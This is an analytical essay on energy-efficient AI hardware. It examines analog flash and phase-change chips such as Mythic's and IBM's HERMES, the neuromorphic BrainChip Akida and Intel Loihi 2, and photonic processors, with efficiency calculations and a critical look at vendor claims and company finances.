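Flash is a poor memory for values that change often because, as Katti and colleagues note, it is slow to program, needs high operating voltages and wears out with repeated writes. *Applications and Techniques for Fast Machine Learning in Science* (2021) explains that these drawbacks matter less for inference because the owner rewrites the cells only to install a new model. According to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026), the cells in Mythic's next chips will survive 100,000 writes and hold their data for ten years. That is enough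 to install a new model 27 times a day for those ten years, but a long training run that updated the weights at every step could wear out the cells.

### Noise, drift and heat

Microchip says its cell can store up to 8 bits, or 256 levels, with a read current of a few nanoamps. If the largest current is 5 nanoamps, a disturbance of about 0.02 nanoamps shifts the reading by a full level. *Temperature-Insensitive Analog Vector-by-Matrix Multiplier Based on 55 nm NOR Flash Memory Cells* (2016) reports a precision and a temperature drift of a few per cent for a simple prototype. An error of 3% of the range leaves about 33 distinguishable levels, or five bits, so a cell that can store 8 bits won't necessarily multiply with 8-bit precision.

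Random noise partly averages out when a wire adds up many cells. Drift, a slow change in the stored value, is harder to remove. It is especially strong in phase-change memory, the type HERMES uses. Each phase-change cell contains a material that can be crystalline, which conducts well, or glassy, which conducts badly, and electrical pulses set the mixture. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, describe the drift of its conductance G as

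G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where t is the time since programming, t₀ is the time of the first reading and ν differs slightly from cell to cell. With ν = 0.05, a cell has lost 29% of its conductance by the time t is 1,000 times t₀. With ν = 0.06, it has lost 34%. The chip can scale up all its outputs to correct the average loss, but two cells that started out equal still end up 7% apart. Le Gallo and colleagues apply a correction of this kind and find that the error still grows with time.

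Heat adds to the problem, and it is worse at the edge. *Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift* notes that large computing facilities can cool their chips continuously, while power-limited edge devices cannot. A camera behind a windscreen may start the day below freezing and end it in full sun. In *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells*, Antolini, Franchi Scarselli and colleagues (2021) studied a memory made for automotive use and still had to design special programming pulses to reduce its noise, drift and variation between cells. Moyer says in *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability* that manufacturing and environmental variation has troubled other analog AI efforts too. Fixed weights make analog memory better suited to inference than to training, but its sensitivity to temperature is a reason to prefer the data centre over the edge.

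### Why HERMES has two efficiency figures

HERMES has 64 cores, each with a grid of 256 by 256 weights, for a total of about 4.2 million. Multiplying by all of them once takes 8.4 million operations. Le Gallo and colleagues measured this in two modes:

| | Low-precision mode | High-precision mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 133 nanoseconds | 520 nanoseconds |
| Energy | 0.86 microjoules | 3.38 microjoules |
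| Efficiency | 9.76 TOPS per watt | 2.48 TOPS per watt |

Inputs and weights can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations of sign. In the low-precision mode, the chip handles all four in one pulse by sending current forwards through some cells and backwards through others. Phase-change cells conduct slightly differently in the two directions, which distorts the sum. In the high-precision mode, the chip uses four pulses, one for each combination, and always sends the current the same way. The chip draws about 6.5 watts in either mode, so the high-precision mode, which takes four times as long, uses four times the energy.

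All of the accuracy results come from the high-precision mode, so 2.48 is the figure that corresponds to them. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the chip classified 92.81% correctly, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software. Le Gallo and colleagues had trained the network to tolerate noise. They estimate that the chip computes about as precisely as a digital chip with three- to four-bit weights.

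Even the 2.48 figure leaves out the digital work between multiplications. One layer of the image network has 2,016 × 224 weights and needs about 0.9 million operations. At the 1.74 TOPS per watt measured for this layer, the analog multiplications use about 0.52 microjoules. The whole layer uses 1.51 microjoules, because digital circuits also scale the results, combine them and move them between cores. The layer therefore achieves about 0.6 TOPS per watt, and roughly two-thirds of its energy goes to work other than multiplication.

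Results for flash are similar. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a test chip that joins a logic chip to a stack of flash cells and achieves up to 4.2 TOPS per watt, also with weights equivalent to three to four bits. The chip's main advance is its density of 4.8 million weights per square millimetre.

### Mythic's first products and the crisis of 2022

Mythic unveiled its first chips, the M1108 series, in November 2020. When the company raised $70 million in May 2021, it had not yet reported any sales revenue (AIwire, 2021). A Mythic executive said customers in video surveillance, industrial equipment, augmented and virtual reality, and drones were interested.

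That summer, Mythic introduced the M1076. Vision Systems Design's *Mythic* listing gives it 76 analog tiles, room for 80 million weights and a peak speed of 25 TOPS. Le Gallo and colleagues list a lower measured speed, 16.6 TOPS, for a Mythic chip with the same number of tiles and weights. They put its efficiency at 5.2 TOPS per watt for the multiplications, which implies a power draw of about 3.2 watts. Mehonic and colleagues give 3.3 TOPS per watt for the whole system, and 3.73 watts when it tracks people's poses in video.

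In November 2022, Mythic's vice president of engineering, Ty Garibay, wrote on LinkedIn that the company "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue". By then it had raised $165.2 million, according to *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022).

Investors put another $13 million into Mythic in March 2023. Edge Industry Review's *Mythic secures $13M for edge AI chip; Lockheed Martin Ventures among investors* puts the total raised up to that point at $178 million and says co-founder Dave Fick became chief executive. FinSMEs reported that Mythic was already shipping the M1076 to Lockheed Martin, the American defence company. This is the closest Mythic came to winning a first edge customer, but Lockheed's venture arm had also invested in Mythic, so the sales are weaker evidence of demand than sales to an unconnected buyer.

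### The claim of a hundredfold advantage

Taner Ozcelik, who had founded NVIDIA's automotive division, became Mythic's chief executive in June 2024. In December 2025, the company raised $125 million in a round led by the venture capital firm DCVC. With the earlier $178 million, its total funding comes to about $303 million, although SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) gives the total as "more than $175 million".

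When it announced the round, Mythic (2025) claimed that its chips are 100 times more energy-efficient than the best GPUs. It said they perform 120 TOPS per watt and use 17 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) for a multiplication and an addition together. Two operations for 17 femtojoules works out to 118 TOPS per watt, so the 120 figure seems to cover only the analog arithmetic, not the rest of the chip. Mythic's figure for GPUs, however, includes the energy used to move data to and from memory. An efficiency of 120 TOPS per watt would be 21 times the H100's rated 5.65.

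The published measurements of Mythic's hardware, 3.3 and 5.2 TOPS per watt, come from its first generation. For its new chips, the company cites internal benchmarks, including up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as NVIDIA's best GPUs on models with a trillion weights. Microchip was more cautious in March 2026, announcing that Mythic's processors "are targeted to be" up to 100 times more efficient than GPUs. Until someone independently tests a complete system, the hundredfold advantage is best read as a design goal.

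### The 5% that stays digital

In *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Ozcelik says that matrix multiplication is about 95% of the problem and the other 5% needs a digital processor. Mythic announced in May 2026 that it had acquired Videantis, a German designer of such processors (Mythic, 2026).

The remaining 5% can decide how efficient the whole system is. Suppose every operation takes the same energy on a GPU, and analog circuits do 95% of them with a hundredth of that energy. If the rest still take as much as before, the total falls to

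0.95/100 + 0.05 = 0.0595

of the GPU's energy, which is about a 17-fold saving. Even if the analog part used no energy at all, the saving could not exceed 20-fold. A hundredfold saving for the whole system therefore requires a digital part that is also far more efficient than a GPU, and this is probably the best reason for Mythic to buy a specialist in low-power digital design. HERMES points the same way, since digital work and data movement already take most of the energy in its measured layer.

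Mythic's chips have always combined analog and digital circuits. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2024) describes the earlier design as having a small general-purpose processor, a vector engine and digital memory beside the flash array. IBM left such digital components out of another research chip, which ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* says a marketable product would need those components.

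For language models, the digital share may exceed 5%, because the key-value cache changes too often for flash. In a standard model with layers 4,096 numbers wide, comparing each new token with the cached ones accounts for about 4% of the arithmetic in a 1,000-token conversation and about 29% in a 10,000-token one. A network that recognises objects in a camera image has fixed weights throughout, so it suits flash better.

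### Competing with digital chips on price

Mythic's rivals at the edge are mostly cheap digital accelerators. The table lists two that went on sale in 2024, with their manufacturers' ratings and launch prices.

| | Hailo-8 on a Raspberry Pi board | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 26 TOPS | 67 TOPS |
| Power | about 2.5 W (typical) | up to 25 W |
| Peak TOPS per watt (calculated) | about 10 | about 2.7 |
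| Memory | on the chip, with no separate memory | 8 GB |
| Launch price | $110 | $249, as a complete small computer |

The Hailo-8 offers about the same peak speed as the M1076 at similar or lower power, without analog noise or drift. The Jetson is less efficient, but it has enough memory for a small language model and runs NVIDIA's widely used software. Peak ratings are only a rough guide. Mythic also made its first chips in an old 40-nanometre process, so newer ones could improve a good deal. Still, a buyer in 2024 could get this much digital performance for little money, so a newcomer had to offer enough extra to justify learning new tools.

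Low prices make it hard to recover the cost of developing a chip. At a gross profit of $20 per chip, Mythic would have needed to sell more than eight million chips to earn back the $165.2 million it had raised by 2022. The four kinds of customer that showed interest in 2021 also each need different software, camera connections and safety checks. A data-centre supplier can recover the same engineering cost from a few very large orders.

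Videantis is an example of success at the edge. Its managing director, Carsten Reuter, told Harold that its design is in rear-view cameras in more than 30 million cars, and that no competing product could match it at the same price. Yet the company had only about 20 people, and it licensed the design to a large chipmaker instead of selling chips itself. Safety qualification took two years, even with a lot of help from Continental, the car-parts supplier that built the camera. A small company without such a partner would have had to pay its engineers for those two years before earning anything from the product.

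Honda's work with Mythic will take longer. Honda (2026) announced in February that it had invested in Mythic and that the two would develop a car chip together. Converge Digest's *Honda and Mythic to Co-Develop Analog AI SoC* gives a timetable of vehicle tests in the late 2020s and production in the early 2030s. If Mythic's $125 million had to last until 2031, the company could spend about $25 million a year. Honda is still researching digital chips, and it describes the investment partly as a way to follow Mythic's technology and adapt to change.

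Digital chips will keep improving in the meantime. According to Katti and colleagues, computing efficiency has historically doubled every 1.57 years, which would give a ninefold gain in five years. They expect the trend to flatten as ordinary transistors approach their limits, and this slowdown would be the strongest argument for backing an analog chip that won't reach cars until the 2030s.

Start-ups also depend on investors' patience. Byrne's *AI and ADAS Venture Funding Slows* connects the earlier boom in chip funding with near-zero interest rates and describes a later slowdown everywhere but China. A company with working hardware can run out of money while it waits for customers to finish testing, so Mythic's problems in 2022 don't prove that its chips were bad.

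### What a power-limited buyer would pay for

Longer battery life is the obvious attraction, but the gain depends on how much of a device's energy goes to AI. *Green Edge AI* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites a smartphone object-tracking app in which inference takes just over 20% of the energy. At 20%, making inference ten times more efficient lengthens battery life by 22%. Making it 100 times more efficient raises the gain only to 25%, so the buyer would pay very little for the last tenfold improvement.

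DCVC's *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI’s power wall* mentions drones that need to triple their flying time while running AI. More efficient inference could triple flying time only if inference used at least two-thirds of the drone's power, which is unlikely in an ordinary drone because the propellers use so much.

Efficiency is worth more when a device has a strict power limit. The Videantis camera is a cube about 2 centimetres wide and uses less than a watt, including the processing for emergency braking. A chip that draws 5 watts may overheat in a sealed case that small, whatever the size of the battery. With a one-watt budget, going from 10 TOPS per watt to a true 100 would raise the available compute from 10 TOPS to 100, enough to run much better vision models on the same camera. Mythic is aiming Starlight at buyers with this kind of limit. It says the sensing device uses less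 than a watt and improves images in low light.

Flash also keeps its weights without power, so a camera that is idle most of the time can switch its chip off completely and restart without reloading the model. Military buyers may pay well for such features, because a lighter battery or a cooler device can matter more to them than a low price. Local inference also helps cars and robots, which can't always wait for a server, but a digital chip avoids that delay just as well as an analog one. Mao and colleagues put the round trip to the cloud at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a car at motorway speed travels about 3 metres in 100 milliseconds.

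### From the edge to data centres

When Ozcelik took over in 2024, Mythic (2024) named robotics, defence, security, homes and consumer devices as its markets. By December 2025, it listed data centres first among its four target industries, ahead of cars, robots and defence. The change is some evidence that edge sales alone cannot support a new analog chip company, at least at the prices and volumes Mythic found. It also suggests that investors now expect more money from data centres.

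It is weaker evidence about who will buy first. Mythic's known shipments went to edge customers, and it says the US Department of Defense, carmakers and defence companies have validated its chips, but it doesn't name a cloud company. Honda still describes Mythic's business as edge computing. So far, Mythic's edge business has won a few customers, with little evidence of repeat orders, while its data-centre business consists of plans. These plans all involve running trained models, so they fit the prediction that inference will come before training.

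A data-centre product would also need much denser chips. Mythic's first-generation chips hold 80 million weights each, so a model with a trillion weights would fill 12,500 of them and draw about 47 kilowatts, at 3.73 watts per chip. Thirteen H100s could hold the same model at 8 bits and would draw about 9 kilowatts. Mythic says its new chips scale easily to models of this size. At the density in *3D-NAND-CIM*, the weights alone would cover about 0.2 square metres of silicon, or three full 300-millimetre wafers.

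## BrainChip's Akida and Intel's Loihi 2: neuromorphic chips beside sensors

EnCharge and Mythic use analog circuits to reduce the energy needed for each multiplication. BrainChip, an Australian-listed company based in California, and Intel, the American processor maker, instead designed neuromorphic chips that skip most multiplications. BrainChip sells its Akida chips for use beside cameras, microphones and radars, whereas Intel's Loihi 2, introduced in 2021, remains a research chip. Katti and colleagues forecast low-power inference for chips like these, so their prediction about the edge should be most accurate here.

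### A camera on a still scene

An ordinary neural network processes every video frame from scratch. Suppose a camera produces 30 frames per second, each with 640 × 480 = 307,200 pixels, and the network's first layer applies 16 filters of 3 × 3 weights at every pixel. That takes 9 × 16 = 144 multiplications per pixel, or about 44 million per frame and 1.3 billion per second of video. The chip does the same work even if the camera points at a closed door and the picture doesn't change.

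An event-driven chip keeps the layer's last result and works out only what has changed. If x is the previous frame and Δ is the change since then,

W(x + Δ) = Wx + WΔ

The chip has already stored Wx, and a pixel that hasn't changed has a zero in Δ, so it needs no multiplications. If 1% of the pixels change, the layer needs about 442,000 multiplications, a hundredth of the usual number. The layer then passes on only the changes in its own output, and the next layer does the same. The result is exact if the chip counts every change. Designers usually accept a small error and have the chip ignore changes below some threshold, because otherwise sensor noise would constantly trigger work.

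Spiking chips send each message as a single pulse, or spike. A spiking unit adds up the weights of the inputs that spike, lets the total leak away slowly, and sends its own spike when the total reaches a threshold. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 1 and three inputs with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. If the first two spike, the total is 0.7, which is below the threshold. If a tenth of that leaks away before the third input spikes, the total becomes 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13, so the unit spikes and resets. Because a spike is either present or absent, the unit only has to add weights, not multiply them.

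Finding the changes also takes work, because a system with an ordinary camera has to compare all 307,200 pixels with the previous frame. If a subtraction takes as much work as a multiplication, these comparisons cut the saving from 100-fold to about 59-fold. An event camera avoids them because each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes.

### When most of the picture changes

A conventional chip reads pixels and weights in a fixed order, which takes little energy. An event-driven chip has to label each change with its position, send it to the right units and fetch weights in an unpredictable order. Suppose this makes each multiplication cost five times as much energy. For the layer above, the totals per frame are then:

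| Share of pixels that change | Multiplications | Energy compared with a conventional chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 million | 5% |
| 5% | 2.2 million | 25% |
| 20% | 8.8 million | 100% |
| 100% | 44 million | 500% |

If an event-driven multiplication uses k times as much energy as a conventional one, the chip saves energy only while the share of changing inputs stays below 1/k. A camera on a moving car or drone is close to the bottom row, because nearly every pixel changes in nearly every frame.

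Changes also spread from layer to layer. A changed pixel affects a 3 × 3 patch of results in the first layer and, if the second layer's filters are the same size, a 5 × 5 patch in the second. If the 1% of changed pixels are scattered across the picture, up to 9% of positions change after one layer and up to 25% after two, which is past the break-even point. If they form a single block of about 55 × 55 pixels, such as a person walking past, the affected area grows only to about 59 × 59 after two layers, or 1.1% of the picture. Event-driven chips therefore work best with a fixed camera and a few compact moving objects.

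A neuromorphic chip can still save some energy when much of the image is changing, because many networks set negative results to zero and the chip can skip those zeros in later layers. But designers can build zero-skipping into conventional accelerators too, and a conventional chip can also sleep until a low-power motion detector wakes it. If nothing moves for 99% of the day, sleeping saves nearly as much energy as event-driven processing does. BrainChip markets its smallest Akida design, Pico, partly as the detector in such a system. BrainChip (2026) gives doorbells and wearables as examples, with Pico waking a larger processor only when something relevant happens.

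### Digital circuits, arranged like a nervous system

Neuromorphic chips need not be analog. BrainChip describes Akida as fully digital, and Loihi 2 is also digital. *BrainFreeze* compares five large neuromorphic systems and lists the first Loihi, TrueNorth and SpiNNaker as digital and only BrainScaleS and Neurogrid as analog. The term "neuromorphic" therefore refers to how the chips are organised.

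Neuromorphic engineering began with analog circuits. Furber traces it to Carver Mead's group at Caltech in the 1980s, which built on a similarity between the equations for current in certain transistors and those for ions flowing in nerve cells. Designers of digital chips copy the brain at a higher level and solve such equations with ordinary logic or software. Their chips avoid the drift and sensitivity to heat that affect the kind of memory Mythic uses.

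Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, who leads a group working on neuromorphic sensors, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while digital technology kept improving. He still sees a use for mixed analog and digital circuits at the sensor. Over the next few years, he expects sparse computing, which skips inactive values, to appear increasingly in mass-produced phones, wearables and robots. That would support the prediction that edge devices will be the entry point for sparse computing, but it might not help companies like BrainChip, since phone makers could build it into accelerators they already design.

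### Muir and Sheik's route to market

Muir and Sheik (2025), in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, argue that the field is ready for widespread adoption after several false starts. Both have worked at SynSense, which makes neuromorphic chips, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

Muir and Sheik argue in part that training spiking networks has become routine. Ordinary training measures how a small change in a weight changes the error, but a spike either happens or doesn't, so a small change usually has no effect. The standard remedy is to replace the sudden jump with a smooth slope during the backward pass only. Developers can then train a spiking network on GPUs with much the same tools as any other network. Muir and Sheik also point to the shift from analog to digital designs, which makes it easier to install the same application on many devices. They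 expect the chips to be used in battery-powered devices, connected sensors and consumer wearables.

They want the field to learn from tensor processors, the GPUs and similar chips that do matrix multiplication for AI. GPUs were already selling in large numbers to video game players when NVIDIA released CUDA in 2007, a programming system that let developers use GPUs for other kinds of work. Later, software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch let researchers describe a network without knowing much about the chip underneath. A neuromorphic company that follows this example would accept models in the form developers already use. BrainChip's MetaTF software does this by taking models built in TensorFlow or PyTorch and preparing them for Akida.

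The games market funded the development of GPUs long before AI did, but neuromorphic chips have no similar market. Delbruck describes commercialisation as a series of small steps "funded by on-going profits", and BrainChip doesn't yet have such profits.

Katti and colleagues, citing Muir and Sheik, list the choices a company faces in bringing a chip to market: the type of signal, how closely to combine memory and computing, whether the chip should learn, and which applications to pursue. BrainChip has chosen digital signals, on-chip memory and sensor tasks. It also advertises on-chip learning, but its customers can train models on ordinary hardware first.

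### What fits in one megabyte

BrainChip (2026) announced on 30 June that its AKD1500 chip was commercially available. The chip draws less than 300 milliwatts when paired with a full application processor and less than 200 with a simple microcontroller. GlobalFoundries makes it in a 22-nanometre process.

The AKD1500 has 1 MB of on-chip memory, enough for about one million 8-bit weights or two million 4-bit ones, minus the space activations need. That is far too little for ResNet-50, which has 26 million weights. The chip suits much smaller networks that recognise a few spoken words, spot an unusual vibration or classify a radar signal.

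Staying within 1 MB saves a lot of energy because the device needs no separate memory chip. According to *Neuromorphic engineering*, loading a byte from off-chip memory takes about a thousand times as much energy as an addition. The AKD1500 avoids these loads even when every input changes, so some of its advantage doesn't come from event-based processing. Any digital chip with a small enough model could save energy the same way.

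BrainChip loosely puts the chip's speed at near one TOPS, which would be roughly 3 TOPS per watt at 300 milliwatts. The Hailo-8, a conventional digital accelerator, is rated at about 10 TOPS per watt but typically draws 2.5 watts, too much for many battery-powered sensors. A peak rating also doesn't account for the work an event-driven chip skips. Measuring energy per correct detection, at equal accuracy, would show which chip is better for a given sensor. BrainChip's launch announcement instead contrasts its chip with unnamed "traditional AI accelerators."

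Even a very efficient neuromorphic chip has to be in sleep mode most of the time if the device's battery must last for years. BrainChip announced that one customer, Neuromorphyx, which makes sensing devices for defence and industry, would evaluate the AKD1500 and build it into a device with an event camera and a battery meant to last several years. A 100-watt-hour battery, about the size of a large laptop's, would run a 300-milliwatt chip for only two weeks. To last two years, the whole device would have to average less than 6 milliwatts, so the chip could run at full power less than 2% of the time.

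### BrainChip's announcements and its accounts

The June announcement said that several customers had begun receiving "production-volume quantities" of the AKD1500 for defence and wearable uses. BrainChip's *Quarterly Activities Report and Appendix 4C* (2026), filed four weeks later, reported that the company had received a first batch of 2,000 chips and expected commercial shipments from the second half of the year. At most 2,000 production chips could therefore have reached customers by the end of June. BrainChip also planned to put more than 2,000 into development boards and demonstration systems. It expected about 60,000 chips from the full production run, slightly fewer than planned, because more had turned out faulty than expected.

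BrainChip (2026) gives these figures in its half-year report, in US dollars:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product sales | $19,184 | $110,362 |
| Licences | none | $613,826 |
| Development services | $1,004,395 | $498,557 |
| Total revenue | $1,023,579 | $1,222,745 |
| Net loss | $9,360,251 | $12,015,897 |

BrainChip's product sales rose almost sixfold to $110,362 but made up only 9% of revenue. The company spent about 23 times that amount on sales and marketing. If the product sales had come entirely from 2,000 AKD1500 chips, the price would have been $55 each. At that price, the full run of 60,000 would bring in $3.3 million, enough to cover roughly two months of spending at the second-quarter rate. The company had $20.3 million in cash at the end of June and estimated that its funds would last about 4.4 quarters.

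BrainChip now earns more from licences than from chips. A licensee pays to build BrainChip's design into its own chip, and BrainChip may later earn a royalty on each chip sold. One licensee, edgeAI, plans chips for smart electricity meters, and another, ASICLAND, signed in May. Royalties could grow large without BrainChip paying for factories, but they depend on licensees finishing and selling their products. Videantis reached its millions of cars through similar licensing.

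The latest sales news comes from a weak source, an article on a German stock-tip site. *BrainChip Aktie* reports that BrainChip's management said the company had already sold 25% of its original stock of chips, and describes a first order for several thousand chips from Parsons, an American defence contractor. If that order leads to finished products and a second, larger order, BrainChip would meet two of the tests for a first win. The development boards and the plug-in card that BrainChip (2026) launched in September so that developers could evaluate the AKD1500 in an ordinary computer don't count towards either test.

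Market forecasts are little help in judging these sales. When it raised $25 million in December 2025, BrainChip cited a Grand View Research forecast that the neuromorphic computing market would grow by 19.9% a year from 2024 to reach $20.27 billion by 2030. That implies a market of about $6.8 billion in 2024, roughly 240 times Yole Group's estimate of $28 million for the same year, which also includes sensors. The two firms must be counting very different things. Quartr's *BrainChip (BRN) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $1.89 million, which fits much more easily with Yole's figure.

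### Sequora: a design for language models, not a chip

In October 2026, BrainChip (2026) launched Sequora, a chip design that it says can run language models with up to 3 billion parameters on battery-powered devices. BrainChip licenses the design and doesn't sell Sequora chips, so customers must build it into their own chips and pay a factory to manufacture them. The launch announcement quotes praise from the heads of two companies, but it names no licensee and gives no measurements of speed, power or accuracy.

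BrainChip bases its efficiency claim on state-space models. Instead of a growing key-value cache, such a model keeps a fixed-size list of numbers h and updates it with each new token x:

h ← Ah + Bx

The model then calculates its output from h. The matrices A and B come from training, and in some versions they also depend on the token. Because h takes up the same space after ten tokens as after ten thousand, the model has to compress everything it has processed into h and can lose details that a growing cache would have kept.

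This removes the cache problem but not the need to read the weights. Three billion 4-bit weights occupy 1.5 GB, 1,500 times the AKD1500's memory, so they would almost certainly sit in a separate memory chip. Producing ten tokens per second would mean reading 15 GB per second. At Ma and Patterson's estimate of 17 GB per second per watt, that would take nearly 0.9 watts, three times the AKD1500's maximum. An earbud battery of about 0.2 watt-hours would last less than 15 minutes at that power. BrainChip names earbuds as a possible use, and a Sequora model of a few million weights might well run in one, but a 3-billion-weight model is better suited to a device closer in size to a phone.

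BrainChip's next chip of its own is the AKD2500. In August, the company expected to send the finished design to the factory in early December.

### Loihi 2 against laptops and GPUs

Researchers have published more detailed measurements of Loihi 2. *Neuromorphic force-control in an industrial task* (2024) tested a spiking network that controls the force of a robot arm:

| Hardware | Energy per inference | Time per inference |
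|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 53 microjoules | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Laptop processor (Intel Core i7) | 3,800 microjoules | 1.4 milliseconds |
| GPU | a few hundred microjoules | 2.0 milliseconds |

Loihi 2 used about a seventieth of the laptop processor's energy and took about as long. The GPU comparison is looser, because the energy figure comes from another group's work on an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 and the time from a different graphics chip. Loihi 2's energy figure also leaves out the power the hardware draws just by being switched on, which a robot's battery would have to supply too. If that power were 1 watt, each inference would use another 1,500 microjoules, nearly 30 times the reported amount.

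The largest advantage is on a driving task. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024), a survey of earlier comparisons, reports that Loihi 2 used less than a hundredth of the energy of a conventional system on PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images. The Loihi 2 version passed on only changes, as in the still-scene example, even though a car's camera is always moving. The large saving suggests that many values inside the network change little from frame to frame, that the conventional system was inefficient at this task, or both.

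The survey gives a reason to suspect the second. Batching lowers a GPU's energy per image but not a neuromorphic chip's, so the neuromorphic chip's energy advantage shrinks as the batch grows. The survey also found that neither type of chip was clearly faster.

*Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) compared Loihi 2 with NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices, by running spiking networks trained on GPUs to recognise spoken digits. When the Jetson processed one recording at a time, the networks were too small to fill its 1,024 cores. The software also had to start three small programs on the GPU for every time step. Each start took about 10 microseconds, so a recording of 1,000 steps would spend about 30 milliseconds on starting programs. Processing many recordings together reduced the Jetson's energy per recording by up to 20 times but made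 the delays longer.

A single microphone can't supply a batch of recordings, so the one-at-a-time comparison reflects real use at the edge. This supports the prediction that neuromorphic chips will do better there than in data centres, where batches are easy to fill. But it also means the Jetson was a poor choice for the job. A designer recognising spoken digits on battery power would probably use a microcontroller or a tiny digital accelerator, and would need to know how Loihi 2 compares with those.

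The language-model results have a different weakness, which is that the two chips ran different models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) ran a "MatMul-free" model on Loihi 2, which restricts most weights to −1, 0 and 1 so that additions can replace multiplications. After a 500-token prompt, Loihi 2 produced its first token in 99 milliseconds. The Jetson Orin Nano took 659 milliseconds with a model similar to Meta's Llama. The 6.6-fold gain therefore reflects both the chip and the model, and running the MatMul-free model on the Jetson would have separated the two effects.

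The paper also ran the same model on an H100. The GPU processed the prompt faster than Loihi 2, but was more energy-efficient only for long inputs. An H100 must serve many users at once to work efficiently, so beating its energy efficiency on short inputs is a fairly easy test for an edge chip.

Intel researchers took part in the speech and language-model experiments, and Intel produced the PilotNet result. The force-control measurement, led by the German research institute fortiss, is the closest of the four to being independent. None of these tests compared Loihi 2 with a low-power digital accelerator running a quantized model, so they give decent evidence that it beats general-purpose hardware on small tasks with one input at a time, but much weaker evidence that it would beat the best chip a device maker could buy.

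### Intel's long horizon

Katti and colleagues consider Loihi 2's main obstacles to be software, training and the match with applications, rather than its circuits. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* still classes Intel's Loihi systems as research-grade. Intel remains interested in the brain. In June 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced an alliance with Echo Neural Technologies, a company founded by the neurosurgeon Eddie Chang. According to El Financiero's *Intel quiere el ‘santo grial’ de la computación* (2026), which doesn't mention Loihi, the partners want to train AI algorithms directly on recordings of human brain activity, starting with continuous speech.

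Tan also wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, according to *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026). His benchmark is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while today's AI racks draw thousands of times more. Those racks sit in data centres, so if Intel builds a neuromorphic product on that schedule, the company may not target the edge first.

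## Neurophos and Q.ANT: photonic processors aimed at data centres

Neurophos and Q.ANT are building photonic hardware for data centres. Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, Texas, is designing a processor for large language models. It would draw one to two kilowatts, while BrainChip's AKD1500, which sits beside a sensor, draws less than a third of a watt. Q.ANT, a German company that the laser maker Trumpf spun off in 2018, sells rack-mounted servers to supercomputing centres. The physics of optical multiplication largely explains why neither company plans to start at the edge.

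### How light multiplies and adds

A modulator lets through an adjustable share of a beam of light. If a beam carries 0.8 milliwatts and the modulator passes half of it, 0.4 milliwatts come out, so the modulator has multiplied 0.8 by 0.5. In a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, the share depends on the delay between the two halves of the split beam. With no delay, the halves reinforce each other and all the light leaves through the main output, while a delay of half a wavelength makes them cancel there. The share is cos²(φ/2), where φ is the delay expressed as an angle, so a delay of a quarter of a wavelength (90°) lets half the light through.

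A photodetector does the adding by producing a current proportional to the total light that falls on it, so beams of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 milliwatts give the same current as a single beam of 0.8 milliwatts. The beams need different colours, or some other separation, so that they don't cancel one another on the way. Designers often handle negative weights as flash chips do, by subtracting one detector's current from another's.

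To multiply a list of N numbers by an N by N matrix, the chip encodes each number as the brightness of a beam and splits that beam into N copies. Each copy passes through its own modulator, which holds one weight. Each of the N detectors then collects N beams, one from each input, and outputs one sum.

### Why a larger array wastes less energy on conversion

Such an array performs N × N = N² multiply-adds (a multiplication and an addition together) in one pass. It only has to convert N numbers into light at the start and N sums back into digital form at the end. If each conversion takes an energy E, the pass uses 2NE on conversion, and each multiply-add costs

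2NE / N² = 2E/N

Suppose a conversion takes 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The H100, at 5.65 TOPS per watt, uses about 0.35 picojoules per multiply-add.

| | N = 64 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per pass | 4,096 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversions per pass | 128 | 2,000 |
| Multiply-adds per conversion | 32 | 500 |
| Conversion energy per multiply-add | 0.31 pJ | 0.02 pJ |
| Compared with the H100 | about the same | about an eighteenth |

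The figure of 10 picojoules per conversion is an assumption, and the real one depends on the converter's speed and resolution. Whatever the figure, the larger array uses about a sixteenth as much conversion energy per multiply-add.

Electrical analog arrays follow the same rule, so a 256 by 256 grid in IBM's HERMES chip needs only 256 inputs and 256 outputs. Light's extra advantages are its speed and the lack of wires to charge. In the switched-capacitor arrays from Verma's group, each product of 1 charges a capacitor, and the energy this takes per multiplication doesn't shrink as the array grows.

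The formula leaves out the cost of loading the weights. An N by N matrix has N² of them, and the chip has to set a modulator for each. If setting one takes an energy E_w and the array then processes T lists of inputs before the weights change, each multiply-add costs

2E/N + E_w/T

With N = 1,000 and E_w also at 10 picojoules, each multiply-add takes 10.02 picojoules, about 28 times the H100's figure, if the chip uses the matrix once, and 0.03 picojoules if it uses the matrix 1,000 times. The argument therefore depends on weights staying in place for many inputs.

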